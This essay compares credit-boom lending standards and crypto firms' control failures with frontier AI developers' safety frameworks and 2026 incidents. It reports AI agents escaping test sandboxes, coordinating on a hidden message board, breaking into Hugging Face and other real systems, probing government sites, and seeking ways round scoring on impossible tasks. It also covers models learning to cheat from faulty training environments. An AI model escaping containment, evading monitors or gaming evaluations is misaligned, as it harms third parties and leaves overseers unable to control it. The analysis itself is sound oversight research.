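Refused applications measure lending standards more directly. In *Credit Booms and Lending Standards*, Dell'Ariccia, Igan and Laeven (2009) analysed more than 50 million mortgage applications from 387 American metropolitan areas between 2000 and 2006. Over those years, subprime loans rose from 9 to 20 per cent of new mortgages.

Subprime lenders refused a smaller share of applicants where applications were growing faster. A one-standard-deviation increase in applications (measured on a logarithmic scale) was associated with a refusal rate 4 percentage points lower, and a one-standard-deviation increase in the number of competing lenders with a rate 3 points lower. Both differences are substantial relative to the refusal rate's standard deviation of about 8 points. They persisted after Dell’Ariccia and colleagues accounted for local incomes, unemployment,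 house prices and changes in the kind of people applying. In the later published version, Dell’Ariccia and colleagues (2012) reported that lenders in fast-growing areas also gave less weight to applicants' loan-to-income ratios.

Nothing similar happened with ordinary mortgages. If anything, lenders refused a slightly larger share of those applications as their number rose, but this effect disappeared once the analysis accounted for applicants' characteristics. Any lender can look up an ordinary borrower's credit history, while subprime borrowers are much harder to judge. If that explains the difference, booms weaken standards most where risk is hard to assess, as it is in AI development.

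Established lenders in local subprime markets also refused fewer applications as newcomers took a larger share. The newcomers paid about 2.7 per cent for their funds, compared with 2.9 per cent for the established lenders. Dell'Ariccia and colleagues concluded that local lenders had felt forced to cut standards to keep their customers. High refusal rates do not appear to have attracted the newcomers, since refusal rates and entry were almost uncorrelated.

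An earlier model by Dell'Ariccia and Robert Marquez shows how lenders can stop checking applicants without becoming forgetful or overoptimistic. Suppose a good loan earns 5, a bad one loses 20, and checking an applicant costs 1. In a quiet market, other lenders have already refused many of the applicants, and perhaps 10 per cent of applicants would be bad borrowers. A check then saves 2 on average, which is more than it costs. In a boom, many first-time applicants arrive and may bring the share of bad borrowers down to 4 per cent. A check now saves only 0.8, so the lender approves everyone. The average applicant is better than before, but the lender now makes the bad loans it used to refuse.

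### Why more time would not help

In Bouvard and Lee's model of rushed trades, a firm knowingly skips a useful check, and a compulsory wait would restore that check. The explanations for looser lending, however, don't depend on a deadline. A loan officer who can't recognize a weak borrower gains little from another week with the file, and a lender that considers checks a waste of money won't use the extra week.

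The remedies therefore differ. Berger and Udell suggested giving junior officers early experience of failing loans and assigning veterans to loans that have long been trouble-free. They also thought supervisors might become tougher on a bank the longer it had gone without serious losses. An AI developer could copy all of this, for example by making new safety staff investigate past failures before they review a launch.

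Timing can help tell the two problems apart. Time pressure should weaken controls around launches, with a recovery in between. Fading memory should weaken them slowly over quiet years, until a bad loss restores them. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra soon after the Hugging Face break-in looks a little like a bank tightening its lending after a bust, though the model's test results alone might have justified the decision.

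### Anthropic's changing pause commitment

Bengio and colleagues counted 12 companies that published or updated a safety framework in 2025. Anthropic published its own, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, and has revised it often enough for outsiders to track changes in its standards over several years.

In the first version, Anthropic (2023) defined AI Safety Levels, modelled loosely on the rules for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. Models with more dangerous abilities needed stricter security and safeguards. If Anthropic became able to build stronger models before it could meet these requirements, it would pause training or delay release. It also promised to manage its finances to support a pause, during which customers would keep access to existing models. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* called the pause commitment perhaps the most notable aspect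 of the policy.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, omits that commitment. It separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what Anthropic thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic commits, among other things, to keeping its existing protections against the misuse of models for chemical and biological weapons. Security strong enough to stop a hostile government from stealing a model is now a recommendation to the industry. Anthropic will promote this recommendation but does not promise to follow it alone.

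Anthropic still commits to delays in two situations, both involving models that could automate or greatly accelerate the work of top research teams. If it has clear evidence that it is well ahead, it will wait until it can make a strong case that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that case, it will wait until its own safeguards are as good as theirs. Neither commitment covers a close race in which one competitor is careless, and a boom that funds many developers makes such a race more likely. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the leading team takes fewer precautions as its lead shrinks.

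Anthropic's main reason for the change was that catastrophic risk depends on what every developer does. If a careful developer stopped while others continued, careless developers would set the pace of development, and the careful one could no longer do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

Williams and Freund give another reason for the change in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by the research organisation GovAI. Under the old rules, declaring that a model had crossed a danger threshold could force Anthropic to adopt very expensive safeguards or pause, which gave the company an incentive to conclude that the model had not crossed it. Removing the penalty may make the company's assessments more honest. But the same argument would count against any limit with consequences, including a bank's limit on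 losses, and the usual answer is to have someone independent check the measurement.

### Rivals as a reason to relax

Anthropic changed its position on rivals in stages. In 2023 it wrote that other companies' dangerous models would not justify dangerous models of its own. It allowed an exception only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state about to cause a global catastrophe, and only in consultation with governments.

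By May 2025, a footnote in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* included a much broader exception. Anthropic might lower its own requirements if another frontier developer passed, or was about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, and this posed a serious risk to the world. It reasoned that its own models would then add little to the total risk. It also said it would acknowledge the overall danger and press the American government to regulate. Williams and Freund trace this exception to the second version of the policy, from October 2024, so they regard the 2026 rewrite as less of a break than it first appeared.

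They also point out that Anthropic has reversed its starting point. It used to begin with strong requirements that it could weaken if rivals were careless, and now begins with weaker ones that it will strengthen if rivals are careful or far behind. The starting point matters because developers know little about one another's safeguards. Anthropic concedes in the new policy that it will often lack the information to tell whether either situation applies. It will use its best judgement in such cases, but people tend to keep the starting point when the evidence is unclear.

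### Loosened, tightened or clarified

Anthropic (2026) keeps a public log of revisions. The table sorts the main ones by their effect on what the company must do.

| Date | Change | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Full tests for accumulated improvements every six months instead of three | Loosened |
| October 2024 | A model's ability to copy itself and survive unaided leads to more tests, not automatically to stronger safeguards | Loosened |
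| October 2024 | New threshold for models that can greatly speed up AI research | Tightened |
| March 2025 | New threshold for models that could help state weapons programmes | Tightened |
| March 2025 | No duty to define the next level's tests before reaching the current level | Loosened |
| May 2025 | Security standard no longer covers theft by employees with access to the systems that run the models | Loosened |
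| February 2026 | No commitment to pause regardless of what rivals do | Loosened |
| February 2026 | No separate threshold for models that can replace an entry-level researcher | Loosened |
| February 2026 | Regular risk reports and public safety goals | Tightened |
| April 2026 | Anthropic may pause even when the policy does not require it | Clarified |
| April 2026 | Anthropic's trust may request outside reviews of risk reports | Tightened |

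Some of the loosened rules were probably bad. In 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a round of tests three days late, and explained that the three-month schedule had led staff to test often at the expense of testing well. A developer that tests half as often but finds more problems has not become less careful. Anthropic also dropped a requirement to keep a sixfold safety margin, measured in computing power, between a model and the danger level, because nobody could measure the margin with confidence.

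Anthropic narrowed its security standard on 14 May 2025, eight days before it released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied that standard. It argued that weapons misuse was more likely to come from large numbers of users bypassing a model's safeguards than from an employee stealing the model. The argument is sensible, but the timing was convenient, since the company could have made the same argument a year earlier, when no launch was close.

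The other case concerns the threshold for a model's ability to replace an entry-level researcher. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but said that this was becoming harder to rule out confidently. Crossing it would have required the company to explain how it had reduced the risk of models pursuing harmful aims of their own. Two weeks later, the new policy replaced this threshold with a much higher one. The change loosened Anthropic's obligations less than the timing suggests, because the company had already published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 and the new policy calls for risk reports every three to six months.

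Most of the rules that Anthropic dropped in 2026 could have forced it to pause, while most of the new ones require it to publish something. Williams and Freund value the risk reports because they also cover powerful models that the company uses only internally. But Anthropic still sets its own goals and grades its own progress, and it must get a report independently reviewed only in narrow circumstances. Williams and Freund also doubt that a report admitting unacceptable risk would alarm the public as much as a pause would.

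Williams and Freund had never expected Anthropic to pause, so the loss of the commitment seems smaller to them. But a commitment can influence behavior without anyone invoking it, just as an effective risk manager may seldom have to refuse a trade. Anthropic says the old policy forced its staff to prioritize safety work that competed with commercial aims. It hopes that publishing goals will have the same effect, although the only consequence of missing one would be embarrassment.

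The promise to prepare financially for a pause received less attention. By May 2025, the policy's governance section still called for procedures for pausing training but no longer mentioned money. Anthropic could probably still afford a short pause, despite its later computing commitments. Under the old promise, though, someone would have had to check that it could before the company signed those contracts.

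### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta

OpenAI adopted a similar exception when it revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, saying it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and still keep its safeguards at a more protective level. The exception loosened the framework, but its conditions are useful, particularly the public announcement, because outsiders would at least know when to object.

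Google DeepMind, Google's AI research company, also loosened its framework in February 2025 by stating that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. Meta published its first framework that month, so it had no earlier text to weaken, but its thresholds depended on whether a model would "uniquely" enable a catastrophe. A rival's earlier release of a model with the same ability could therefore make that ability count for less under Meta's thresholds.

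Clauses like these link the developers' standards. One careless release could give several companies grounds to relax their standards, and each company that did so would give the next more reason to follow. Established subprime lenders seem to have loosened their standards in a similar way when newcomers arrived. If OpenAI kept its promise to remain more protective, that would slow the slide.

But the boom has also brought more written standards across the industry. No frontier developer had a framework of this kind before September 2023, and by early 2026 Anthropic and 11 other companies did. Williams and Freund note that laws in California, New York and the European Union have drawn on these frameworks. Companies cannot rewrite those laws at will, as they can their own frameworks.

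### The Center for AI Safety statement

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the American non-profit Center for AI Safety organized a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". According to The Next Web, the signers accused Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organizers also cited Anthropic's decision in February to drop its unilateral commitment to pause, and counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week. The signers ranged from safety researchers to people who want faster AI development, so they presumably agreed that Anthropic's words and actions conflict, but not on what it should do instead.

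Anthropic reasoned in February that a pause by one company would achieve little and could even make the world less safe. Suppose that five developers each create a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe a year, or about 5 per cent altogether. If one pauses and the others carry on unchanged, the total falls to about 4 per cent, which is a worthwhile reduction. The pause makes matters worse only if the other four become, on average, over 25 per cent more dangerous. That could happen if they relied heavily on the absent company's safety research, or if its customers moved to them and the extra revenue funded faster and more reckless work. Anthropic has described this danger but has not estimated its size.

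Any developer can also make this argument, and if all five companies reason that their own contribution is small, none of them pauses and the risk stays at 5 per cent. Anthropic accepts this and therefore favors rules that bind all developers. Williams and Freund agreed that the problem was real, but in early 2026 they thought the company was doing less to promote regulation than its own reasoning required.

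The critics also listed less demanding promises that Anthropic could have made alone, such as a minimum level of staff or spending for its safety goals, or board approval before releasing models above a certain level of ability. Neither would have made the company fall behind its competitors. The critics have a stronger case when they complain about how little Anthropic put in place of the pause commitment than when they demand an unlimited pause by one company.

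### Nothing to forget

The institutional memory hypothesis fits this history poorly in one important respect. Banks' standards are strictest just after a disaster, when loan officers have seen what goes wrong. AI developers wrote their first frameworks before any catastrophe had occurred, so they based them on fears about what might happen rather than on losses they could later forget.

Anthropic dropped its commitment deliberately. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, defended it at length in a personal essay, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He expected some people to be upset and argued that the company had always been free to revise the policy, though it had been easy to get the impression that the commitments were binding. Because the change was deliberate and Anthropic named competition as its reason, it resembles established lenders cutting their standards when new competitors arrive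 more closely than it resembles loan officers slowly losing their skill.

A milder form of the hypothesis may still apply, because fear of an imagined disaster can also fade. The best evidence would be a company that relaxed a rule because of experience that could not have revealed the danger. Some of Anthropic's explanations in 2024 come close. For example, it judged that the requirements it missed had posed minimal risk. But these involved late or imperfect tests of much weaker models, and Anthropic was probably right.

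The frameworks can also weaken without any change to their wording. Anthropic now relies on whether a developer can make a "strong argument" that its models are safe, and it admits that companies may differ greatly on what counts as a good argument. Staff could accept slightly weaker arguments each year, much as large banks lent more freely while their managers reported no change. Giving reviewers a mixture of old and new safety cases with the dates removed could show whether the recent ones would have passed in earlier years.

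## Growth that outruns controls in crypto firms and AI developers

A firm can lose control without loosening its rules if it grows faster than the staff and systems that apply them. It can accept thousands of new customers through its website in a day, but it needs months to recruit and train the people who check those customers.

Suppose a payments firm's software raises 1,000 alerts a month about suspicious transactions, and its staff can review 1,000. The number of alerts then grows by 10 per cent a month, but the firm can only train enough people to review 5 per cent more each month. After a year, about 6,800 alerts are waiting, nearly four months' work for the whole team. If the number of new alerts each month then stops growing and the firm keeps hiring at the same pace, the backlog grows for another 11 months, to about 14,500, before it starts to shrink.

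Nobody in this example has become careless. The firm can't clear the backlog quickly by spending more, because someone has to train the new reviewers and check their work. It can avoid the backlog only by hiring before the customers arrive or turning some away, and both are hard to justify to investors who are paying for growth.

Accounting and security can fall behind in the same way. A firm can count its unread alerts, but it may not notice a missing ledger or an untested barrier until something goes wrong.

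### Investors in a hot market

Competition for deals can keep investors from noticing these gaps. Venture capitalists, who buy shares in young companies, usually examine a company's accounts and talk to its customers before investing, and they often ask for a board seat. But these checks take time, and when several investors want the same deal, the founder can choose the one who asks the fewest questions. Investors therefore face much the same race as Bouvard and Lee's traders.

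The economists Paul Gompers and Josh Lerner studied more than 4,000 venture investments made between 1987 and 1995 and found that when the money flowing into venture funds doubled, the funds paid between 7 and 21 per cent more for their shares, after allowing for the type of company and the general level of share prices. Companies funded at the higher prices were no more successful later, which suggests that the funds were bidding against one another for a limited number of attractive deals.

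Gompers and Lerner did not measure how thoroughly the funds checked the companies they invested in, and funds can pay more without demanding less. Still, a founder who can get a higher price can probably also refuse an unwelcome condition, such as an investor on the board.

A 2013 study by Ramana Nanda and Matthew Rhodes-Kropf found that start-ups that received their first venture funding in a hot market were more likely to go bankrupt. But those that went public were valued more highly on their first day of trading than start-ups first funded in quieter times, and they had more patents, which other inventors cited more often. The pattern held even for the most experienced investors. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf concluded that investors in hot markets back riskier and more innovative companies, rather than simply worse ones. A new idea often needs several rounds of funding, and an investor is more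 willing to fund the first if others are likely to have money for the second.

One benefit of investment booms is that they make possible companies like frontier AI developers, which needed billions of dollars before anyone knew how well their products would sell. But a company can succeed commercially with poor controls, and good controls are harder for an innovative company because nobody has run controls for its business before.

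### FTX

FTX opened in 2019, and in January 2022 investors valued it at $32 billion. FTX went bankrupt that November, and John Ray, who had managed the liquidation of the energy company Enron, took charge. In a court declaration a few days later he wrote, "Never in my career have I seen such a complete failure of corporate controls". FTX had no accurate list of its bank accounts. Employees asked for payments in an online chat, and supervisors approved them with emojis.

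In his first report on the control failures, in April 2023, Ray wrote that 56 companies in the group had produced no financial statements. Staff had left about 80,000 transactions unprocessed in bookkeeping accounts labelled "Ask My Accountant". The group had no dedicated cybersecurity staff, and it kept nearly all its customers' crypto in wallets connected to the internet, which are easier to steal from. The president of its American arm had complained about the lack of proper management. According to Ray, FTX then cut his bonus sharply, and a company lawyer told him to apologize.

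Much of this is what one would expect of a three-year-old company that grew too fast. But FTX's programmers had also given Alameda, the affiliated trading firm, a secret exemption from the rules that applied to other customers, which let it borrow their money almost without limit. That was a deliberate act, and in November 2023 a jury convicted the founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, of fraud. The poor accounts made the theft easier to hide, but FTX could not have prevented it by hiring accountants sooner, because the people at the top did not want anyone to find it. (A few of its subsidiaries did protect their customers' money.)

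Some of FTX's investors did examine the company before investing. Temasek, Singapore's state investment company, put in $275 million. It said afterwards that it had spent about eight months examining FTX and had read its audited accounts, which showed a profit. The venture firm Sequoia, which lost more than $200 million, also said its checks had been rigorous. A skilled liar could have deceived both firms in any market. But outside investors had no seat on FTX's board, and they seem to have checked the company's profits more than its controls. Asking for a full list of its bank accounts would have revealed more than examining its income again.

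### Celsius and Binance

Celsius took deposits of crypto and promised its customers high interest. After it went bankrupt in July 2022, the court appointed a lawyer, Shoba Pillay, to investigate. In her final report, from January 2023, she found that Celsius had set its interest rates to attract customers from competitors, not on the basis of what it earned. From 2018 to June 2022 it owed customers about $1.36 billion more in interest than it had made from their deposits, which in Minsky's terms is Ponzi finance.

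Celsius also tracked its assets poorly, and its rapid growth made this worse. But its problems went beyond controls that lagged behind growth. The company spent hundreds of millions of dollars buying its own token, which supported the price, while telling the public a different story about its business. Staff who reviewed the weekly broadcasts of its chief executive, Alex Mashinsky, cut false statements from the recordings, but they could not stop the problem, and Celsius did not correct the statements for people who had watched live. Mashinsky pleaded guilty to fraud in December 2024.

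Binance, the largest crypto exchange, pleaded guilty in the United States in November 2023 to breaking laws against money laundering and sanctions evasion, and agreed to pay about $4.3 billion. Its founder, Changpeng Zhao, had told staff that it was "better to ask for forgiveness than permission". For years customers could open an account with only an email address, and Binance had never reported a suspicious transaction to the American authorities.

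Unlike FTX and Celsius, Binance still let customers withdraw their coins. But its controls also fell behind by choice. According to the admitted facts, its leaders understood that strict identity checks would drive away customers, and they put growth first. This is evidence that a boom can make it profitable to leave a control out, but it is weaker evidence about companies whose managers want the control to work.

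### Coinbase

Coinbase is the most useful of the four as a comparison for an honest AI developer. It was a licensed, publicly traded American exchange with audited accounts, and nobody found that it had stolen from customers or set out to help criminals. In January 2023 it settled with New York's financial regulator over failures in its anti-money-laundering checks.

According to the regulator's order, Coinbase was signing up 15 times as many customers a month in May 2021 as in January 2020, and by November 2021 it was handling 25 times as many transactions. By late 2021 it had more than 100,000 unreviewed alerts about suspicious transactions and more than 14,000 customers waiting for closer checks. It brought in outside contractors to work through the alerts but did not supervise them well enough, and much of their work was poor. Some reports of suspected crime reached the authorities months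 late.

Coinbase had plenty of money. It made a profit of about $3.6 billion in 2021, and the regulator later required it to spend about 1.4 per cent of that amount, $50 million, on compliance, in addition to paying a $50 million penalty. But Coinbase had not acquired enough trained staff and working systems before the customers arrived.

A lag in controls can begin innocently and still become a choice, even if no one intends to deceive. Once managers know about a backlog, they make a decision each month that they keep accepting new customers at full speed. For an AI developer, it is therefore useful to ask what managers did after they learned that a control had fallen behind.

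### OpenAI and Hugging Face

The AI incidents of 2026 took place during tests. To measure how well a model can hack, a developer gives it exercises in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, and turns off some of the safeguards used for customers, because these would hide the model's full ability. The test is safe only if the model cannot get out of the sandbox. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how AI agents, models that carry out long tasks by themselves, got out in July. They reached the internet through an internal service meant only to supply software, and then broke into the systems of Hugging Face.

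The fullest outside account comes from two employees of METR and one of Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack, apparently mainly to find out how the test would be scored.

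Faults in the test contributed. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of its 898 tasks, and some of these may have been impossible. These tasks made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the message board, because agents that could not succeed honestly looked for other ways. They gained nothing by it. Most already had an answer that OpenAI's scoring would have accepted, but they kept going because they had read a public description of stricter scoring.

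OpenAI had several chances to stop this, and OpenAI dated them in a separate technical report:

- In late May an internal team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet when it should not have.
- On 27 June a security alert led staff to the test and to the message board. The staff on call advised that it was not necessary to stop the test.
- On 5 July, after the overloaded software service had failed, staff found that agents had taken control of it. They took the service offline and fixed the weaknesses they knew of.
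- On 7 July the tests resumed, and by the next day agents were on the internet again.
- On 19 July another alert, this time about activity in OpenAI's own systems, led to a wider investigation. The next day OpenAI connected it to the break-in that Hugging Face had announced on 16 July.

The decision of 27 June is the most troubling, because the staff had correctly worked out what was going on. But the leaders who handled the outage a week later did not know about the message board or understand its importance. UBS had the same problem before 2008. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) cites the missed signs in asking whether developers' safeguards can keep pace with their models.

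OpenAI also had a control that would probably have helped. It used software to monitor its models' written reasoning in many training runs and most of its internal coding work, but had not extended the monitoring to these tests, where the models had the fewest other restraints. OpenAI estimated that its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may be generous, since the company had improved the monitor after studying the incident.

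The company responded by pausing part of its training, moving staff to security and safety work, and keeping its largest planned training run of this kind on hold. It now expects staff who receive a severe alert to pause the work if they cannot show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, which reverses the burden of proof that applied on 27 June.

In September, OpenAI's agents escaped a sandbox again despite the upgrades, according to *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026). OpenAI had also just disclosed that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on American government websites over the summer, though they apparently obtained nothing private. The company halted training for the second time in three months, said it would resume only when it was confident of additional safeguards, and expected to have to pause again, according to *OpenAI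 pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026). A second escape so soon suggests that OpenAI had restarted some work before it fully understood the weakness, though its willingness to stop again counts in its favor.

### Anthropic's disclosures

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which Claude, its AI model, had broken into real systems, affecting three organisations in total. An outside company, Irregular, had built the tests. Because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, the test machines were connected to the internet, although Claude had been told they were not.

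The barrier was missing in these cases, so no one had to bypass it. In the most serious case, the fictional target shared its name with a real company, and Claude obtained several hundred rows of that company's data. In another, Claude published a harmful software package on a public site, and 15 real systems ran it within about an hour.

Anthropic found a fourth case in August, and the delays before discovery are longer than OpenAI's.

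| Break-in | When it began | When the developer knew | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | 11 July | 20 July | An alert about OpenAI's own systems |
| Anthropic's first three cases | April for the earliest | 24 July | A review prompted by OpenAI's disclosure |
| Anthropic's fourth case | January | August | Staff were collecting records for METR |

Slow detection was one of the five signs of weakening discipline, but these figures are hard to compare. OpenAI's agents were very conspicuous, and Hugging Face had already reported an attack. In Anthropic's case, the two victims it had managed to contact by 30 July had noticed nothing. Anthropic had generally relied on automated reviews of a sample of its test records after the fact. A random tenth of the 141,006 runs would have had slightly less than an even chance of including any of the six, which shows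 why sampling is a poor way to look for rare but serious faults, even though it works well for common ones.

Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a model failure, since Claude had been misled about its surroundings. In September, after further experiments, it withdrew part of this and concluded that the models had interpreted the evidence in ways that allowed them to continue, and had been reckless in pursuing their task. Its tests before release had given no warning of misbehavior this severe. Anthropic said it had relied too heavily on what Claude wrote about its own beliefs because it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly. It then searched about 481 million records and found no other case as serious.

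The next disclosure, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), came on 9 October and covered milder conduct. For example, Claude had submitted a sensitive form on a real website and worked around restrictions to reach data that required payment or a permission code. Some of the sites belonged to government agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases it found had minimal effect, and it briefed the White House and the agencies concerned.

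### Did scale outrun control?

Anthropic says that its growth outran its controls in one respect. The company's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) deals partly with training environments, the practice tasks on which a model earns rewards for success. A badly built task may reward cheating, and a model trained on many such tasks may learn to cheat elsewhere. By the spring of 2026, the company was producing these environments faster than it could vet them. Staff had to decide what to do about each environment that the software flagged, and faults came in faster than they could fix them.

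This closely resembles what happened at Coinbase, with faulty tasks in place of suspicious transactions. Reviewers at both companies sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms. Coinbase had kept operating while it worked through the alerts, but in April, three months before it knew of any break-in, Anthropic froze changes to its environments for about a month and rebuilt its review process. It found problems in more than 10 per cent of the environments in use and allowed those back only after they were repaired.

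Anthropic found a similar gap in its security that month, concluding that its exposure was growing faster than its defences, partly because its staff were using so many AI agents. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams paused most new features. But it still overlooked the tests that outside partners ran, where the break-ins had been happening since January.

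Anthropic suspects that the backlog contributed to the break-ins. To test this, it trained a model on 80 of the faulty environments. In simulated exercises, that model broke out of its sandbox and attacked other systems, behaving worse than several of Anthropic's public models. The experiment shows that a large amount of faulty training can produce this kind of behavior, but not that the much smaller amount left in ordinary training did so. When Anthropic looked for the origin of the biased reasoning in its most worrying case, it found no single root cause, and this reasoning had not become more common during training.

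Other facts fit the growth explanation less well. Checking that a sandbox is sealed before a test begins takes little effort, and a small company can forget to do it as easily as a large one. A misunderstanding with a contractor is also an ordinary mistake. OpenAI's staff found the message board in June and wrongly decided not to stop, but nothing in the report suggests that they were overwhelmed by alerts.

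The models' rapid improvement is another possible explanation. A small flaw in a sandbox is harmless while no model inside can find it. OpenAI said its controls had balanced security and usefulness based on its understanding of the threat at the time, and the agents got out through previously unknown flaws. If this explanation is right, a developer could have kept the same staff and number of tests and still lost control when a stronger model arrived. The explanation fits OpenAI better than Anthropic, because Anthropic's models used basic methods and an open connection.

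Both explanations may be right. Monthly figures for tests, environments and agents, and for the number of people checking them, would help distinguish between the two. Neither company has published these figures.

Some researchers outside the companies put more weight on the missing safeguards. Alan Chan of GovAI told reporters that running models with their cyber safeguards off and testing them too little was "potentially a factor" in some of the incidents, according to Gioino (2026), in *'We can't trust them completely'*. Chan did not name a case. The developers had a good reason to turn the safeguards off, because these tests were meant to measure danger. A developer that never tested its models for hacking would have had none of these break-ins, so the number of incidents is a poor measure of safety discipline. A fairer measure is whether the developer put other protection in place before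 it turned the usual safeguards off, and in mid-2026 neither developer had done enough.

### Investment pressure

No report on these incidents shows that pressure from investors caused them, or links a particular decision to a funding round, a valuation or a promised launch date. Anthropic reported producing environments faster than it could check them, but did not explain the haste. Competition could explain it, as could researchers' eagerness to improve the model.

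Comparing the two companies gives little support to the investment explanation. OpenAI needed new money in late 2026 and had the most alarming incident, in which hundreds of agents cooperated and a warning was ignored. But Anthropic had far less trouble raising money, and its break-ins began six months earlier and went unnoticed for longer. Something the two companies share, such as the pace of competition or their models' abilities, is a more likely explanation than either company's need for cash.

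However, no independent investigator has yet examined whether money influenced OpenAI's decisions. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and studied the agents' behavior over a short period. Their scope excluded OpenAI's investigation and planned repairs, so they could not have learned why the staff on call let the test continue on 27 June, or who wanted the tests running again by 7 July. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report. OpenAI says it is still reviewing how it handled the early warnings, and California's lawsuit over the break-in may bring out internal documents.

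METR's inquiry at Anthropic may go further. Anthropic agreed to give METR eight weeks, which may be extended, and records from beyond the period of the incidents. It will also let employees share confidential information with the investigators, who could ask them who was responsible for checking the internet connection and whether anyone skipped the check because they were rushed.

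## How abundant money can strengthen safety

When Anthropic's controls fell behind its growth in April 2026, it put off work on new products so it could repair the controls. A company about to run out of cash could hardly have afforded the delay. Money pays for testers and helps a company survive delays, and a company with a profitable future has more to lose from an accident. A boom might therefore make AI developers safer. Economists have tested versions of this argument on banks, airlines and mines.

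### Franchise value

A firm's franchise value, which economists who study banks also call charter value, is the future profit it would lose if it failed or lost its licence or reputation. Suppose a gamble would add 10 to a firm's profit this year but carries a 5 per cent chance of ruin. If the firm's franchise value is 100, the expected loss is 5, so the gamble is worth taking. With a franchise value of 1,000, the expected loss rises to 50 and the gamble is not worth taking.

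Hellmann, Murdock and Stiglitz, in *Liberalization, Moral Hazard in Banking, and Prudential Regulation* (2000), built a model of banking on this comparison. Each bank can invest prudently or gamble. A successful gamble pays more, but if it fails, the regulator closes the bank. A bank invests prudently as long as

extra profit from gambling this year ≤ (chance that the gamble fails) × δ*V*, where *V* = π/(1 − δ).

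Here π is the yearly profit from prudent investment, and δ is the value today of one unit of next year's profit. If π is 50 and δ is 0.95, the profits from next year onward are worth 950 today. A 5 per cent chance of losing them costs 47.5, so the bank turns down a gamble that adds 10. If competition cuts the yearly profit to 5, the same chance of losing them costs only 4.75, so the bank takes the gamble.

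Impatience has a similar effect. An owner who plans to sell soon might value next year's profit at only 0.6 of this year's. Future profits of 50 a year are then worth 75 to that owner, and the gamble again looks attractive. A boom can therefore raise or lower franchise value, since it raises expected profits but also attracts competitors and impatient investors.

Hellmann and colleagues worried mainly about competition. In their model, a bank that is almost indifferent between prudence and gambling can profit by offering depositors a slightly higher interest rate, taking customers from careful banks and gambling with the extra money. Requiring banks to hold more capital makes their owners risk more of their own money. But capital is costly, so the requirement also reduces the future profits that give a bank a reason to be careful. If banks are patient enough, the second effect is larger,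 so a stricter capital rule makes gambling more attractive.

Their remedy combined capital rules with a ceiling on deposit rates, which protects banks' profits. They acknowledged that under the American ceiling of the 1960s and 1970s, banks competed by giving away toasters and opening branches instead of raising rates. A rule that protected AI developers' profits might likewise shift competition from prices to launch dates.

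### Banks with something to lose

American banks were stable for decades under deposit insurance, even though it gives depositors little reason to care how their bank uses their money. Serious trouble began only in the early 1980s. To explain the timing, Keeley (1990) argued in *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking* that growing competition had reduced the value of banks' charters, known as franchise value, which led banks to take more risk and hold less capital. An earlier version (Keeley, 1988) used a sample of 85 large bank holding companies between 1970 and 1986. According to Hellmann and colleagues, Keeley's results linked the reforms that increased competition to lower franchise values and more bank failures.

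Demsetz, Saidenberg and Strahan (1996), in *Banks with Something to Lose*, extended this work to 1986–1994, using 938 yearly observations of listed bank holding companies. They measured franchise value as the ratio of a bank's market value to its replacement cost, so a bank valued at $520 million that would cost $500 million to rebuild has a ratio of 1.04. Banks with higher ratios had steadier share prices and held more capital, even after allowing for their size and the growth of the local economy. They made about as many risky loans as other banks but spread them more widely. Franchise value seems to have led these banks to protect themselves better without giving up risky business.

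Park and Peristiani estimated the level of risk above which bank shareholders' potential gain from gambling would outweigh the charter value they might lose. They found that only a small fraction of banks exceeded it, even in the troubled years from 1986 to 1992.

Later evidence is much less favorable. De Nicolò (2025), in *Bank Risk-Taking and Bank Rents*, studied a large sample of American bank holding companies from 1995 to 2023 and found that those with higher measured franchise value held less capital and were more likely to become insolvent. *Charter value and bank stability before and after the global financial crisis* (2019) reports that in developed countries before the crisis, higher charter value went with more risk at very large banks and at large banks pursuing rapid growth. During and after the crisis, it went with less risk. Frontier developers resemble the fast-growing banks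 more than the average bank of the early 1990s, so these results are more relevant here.

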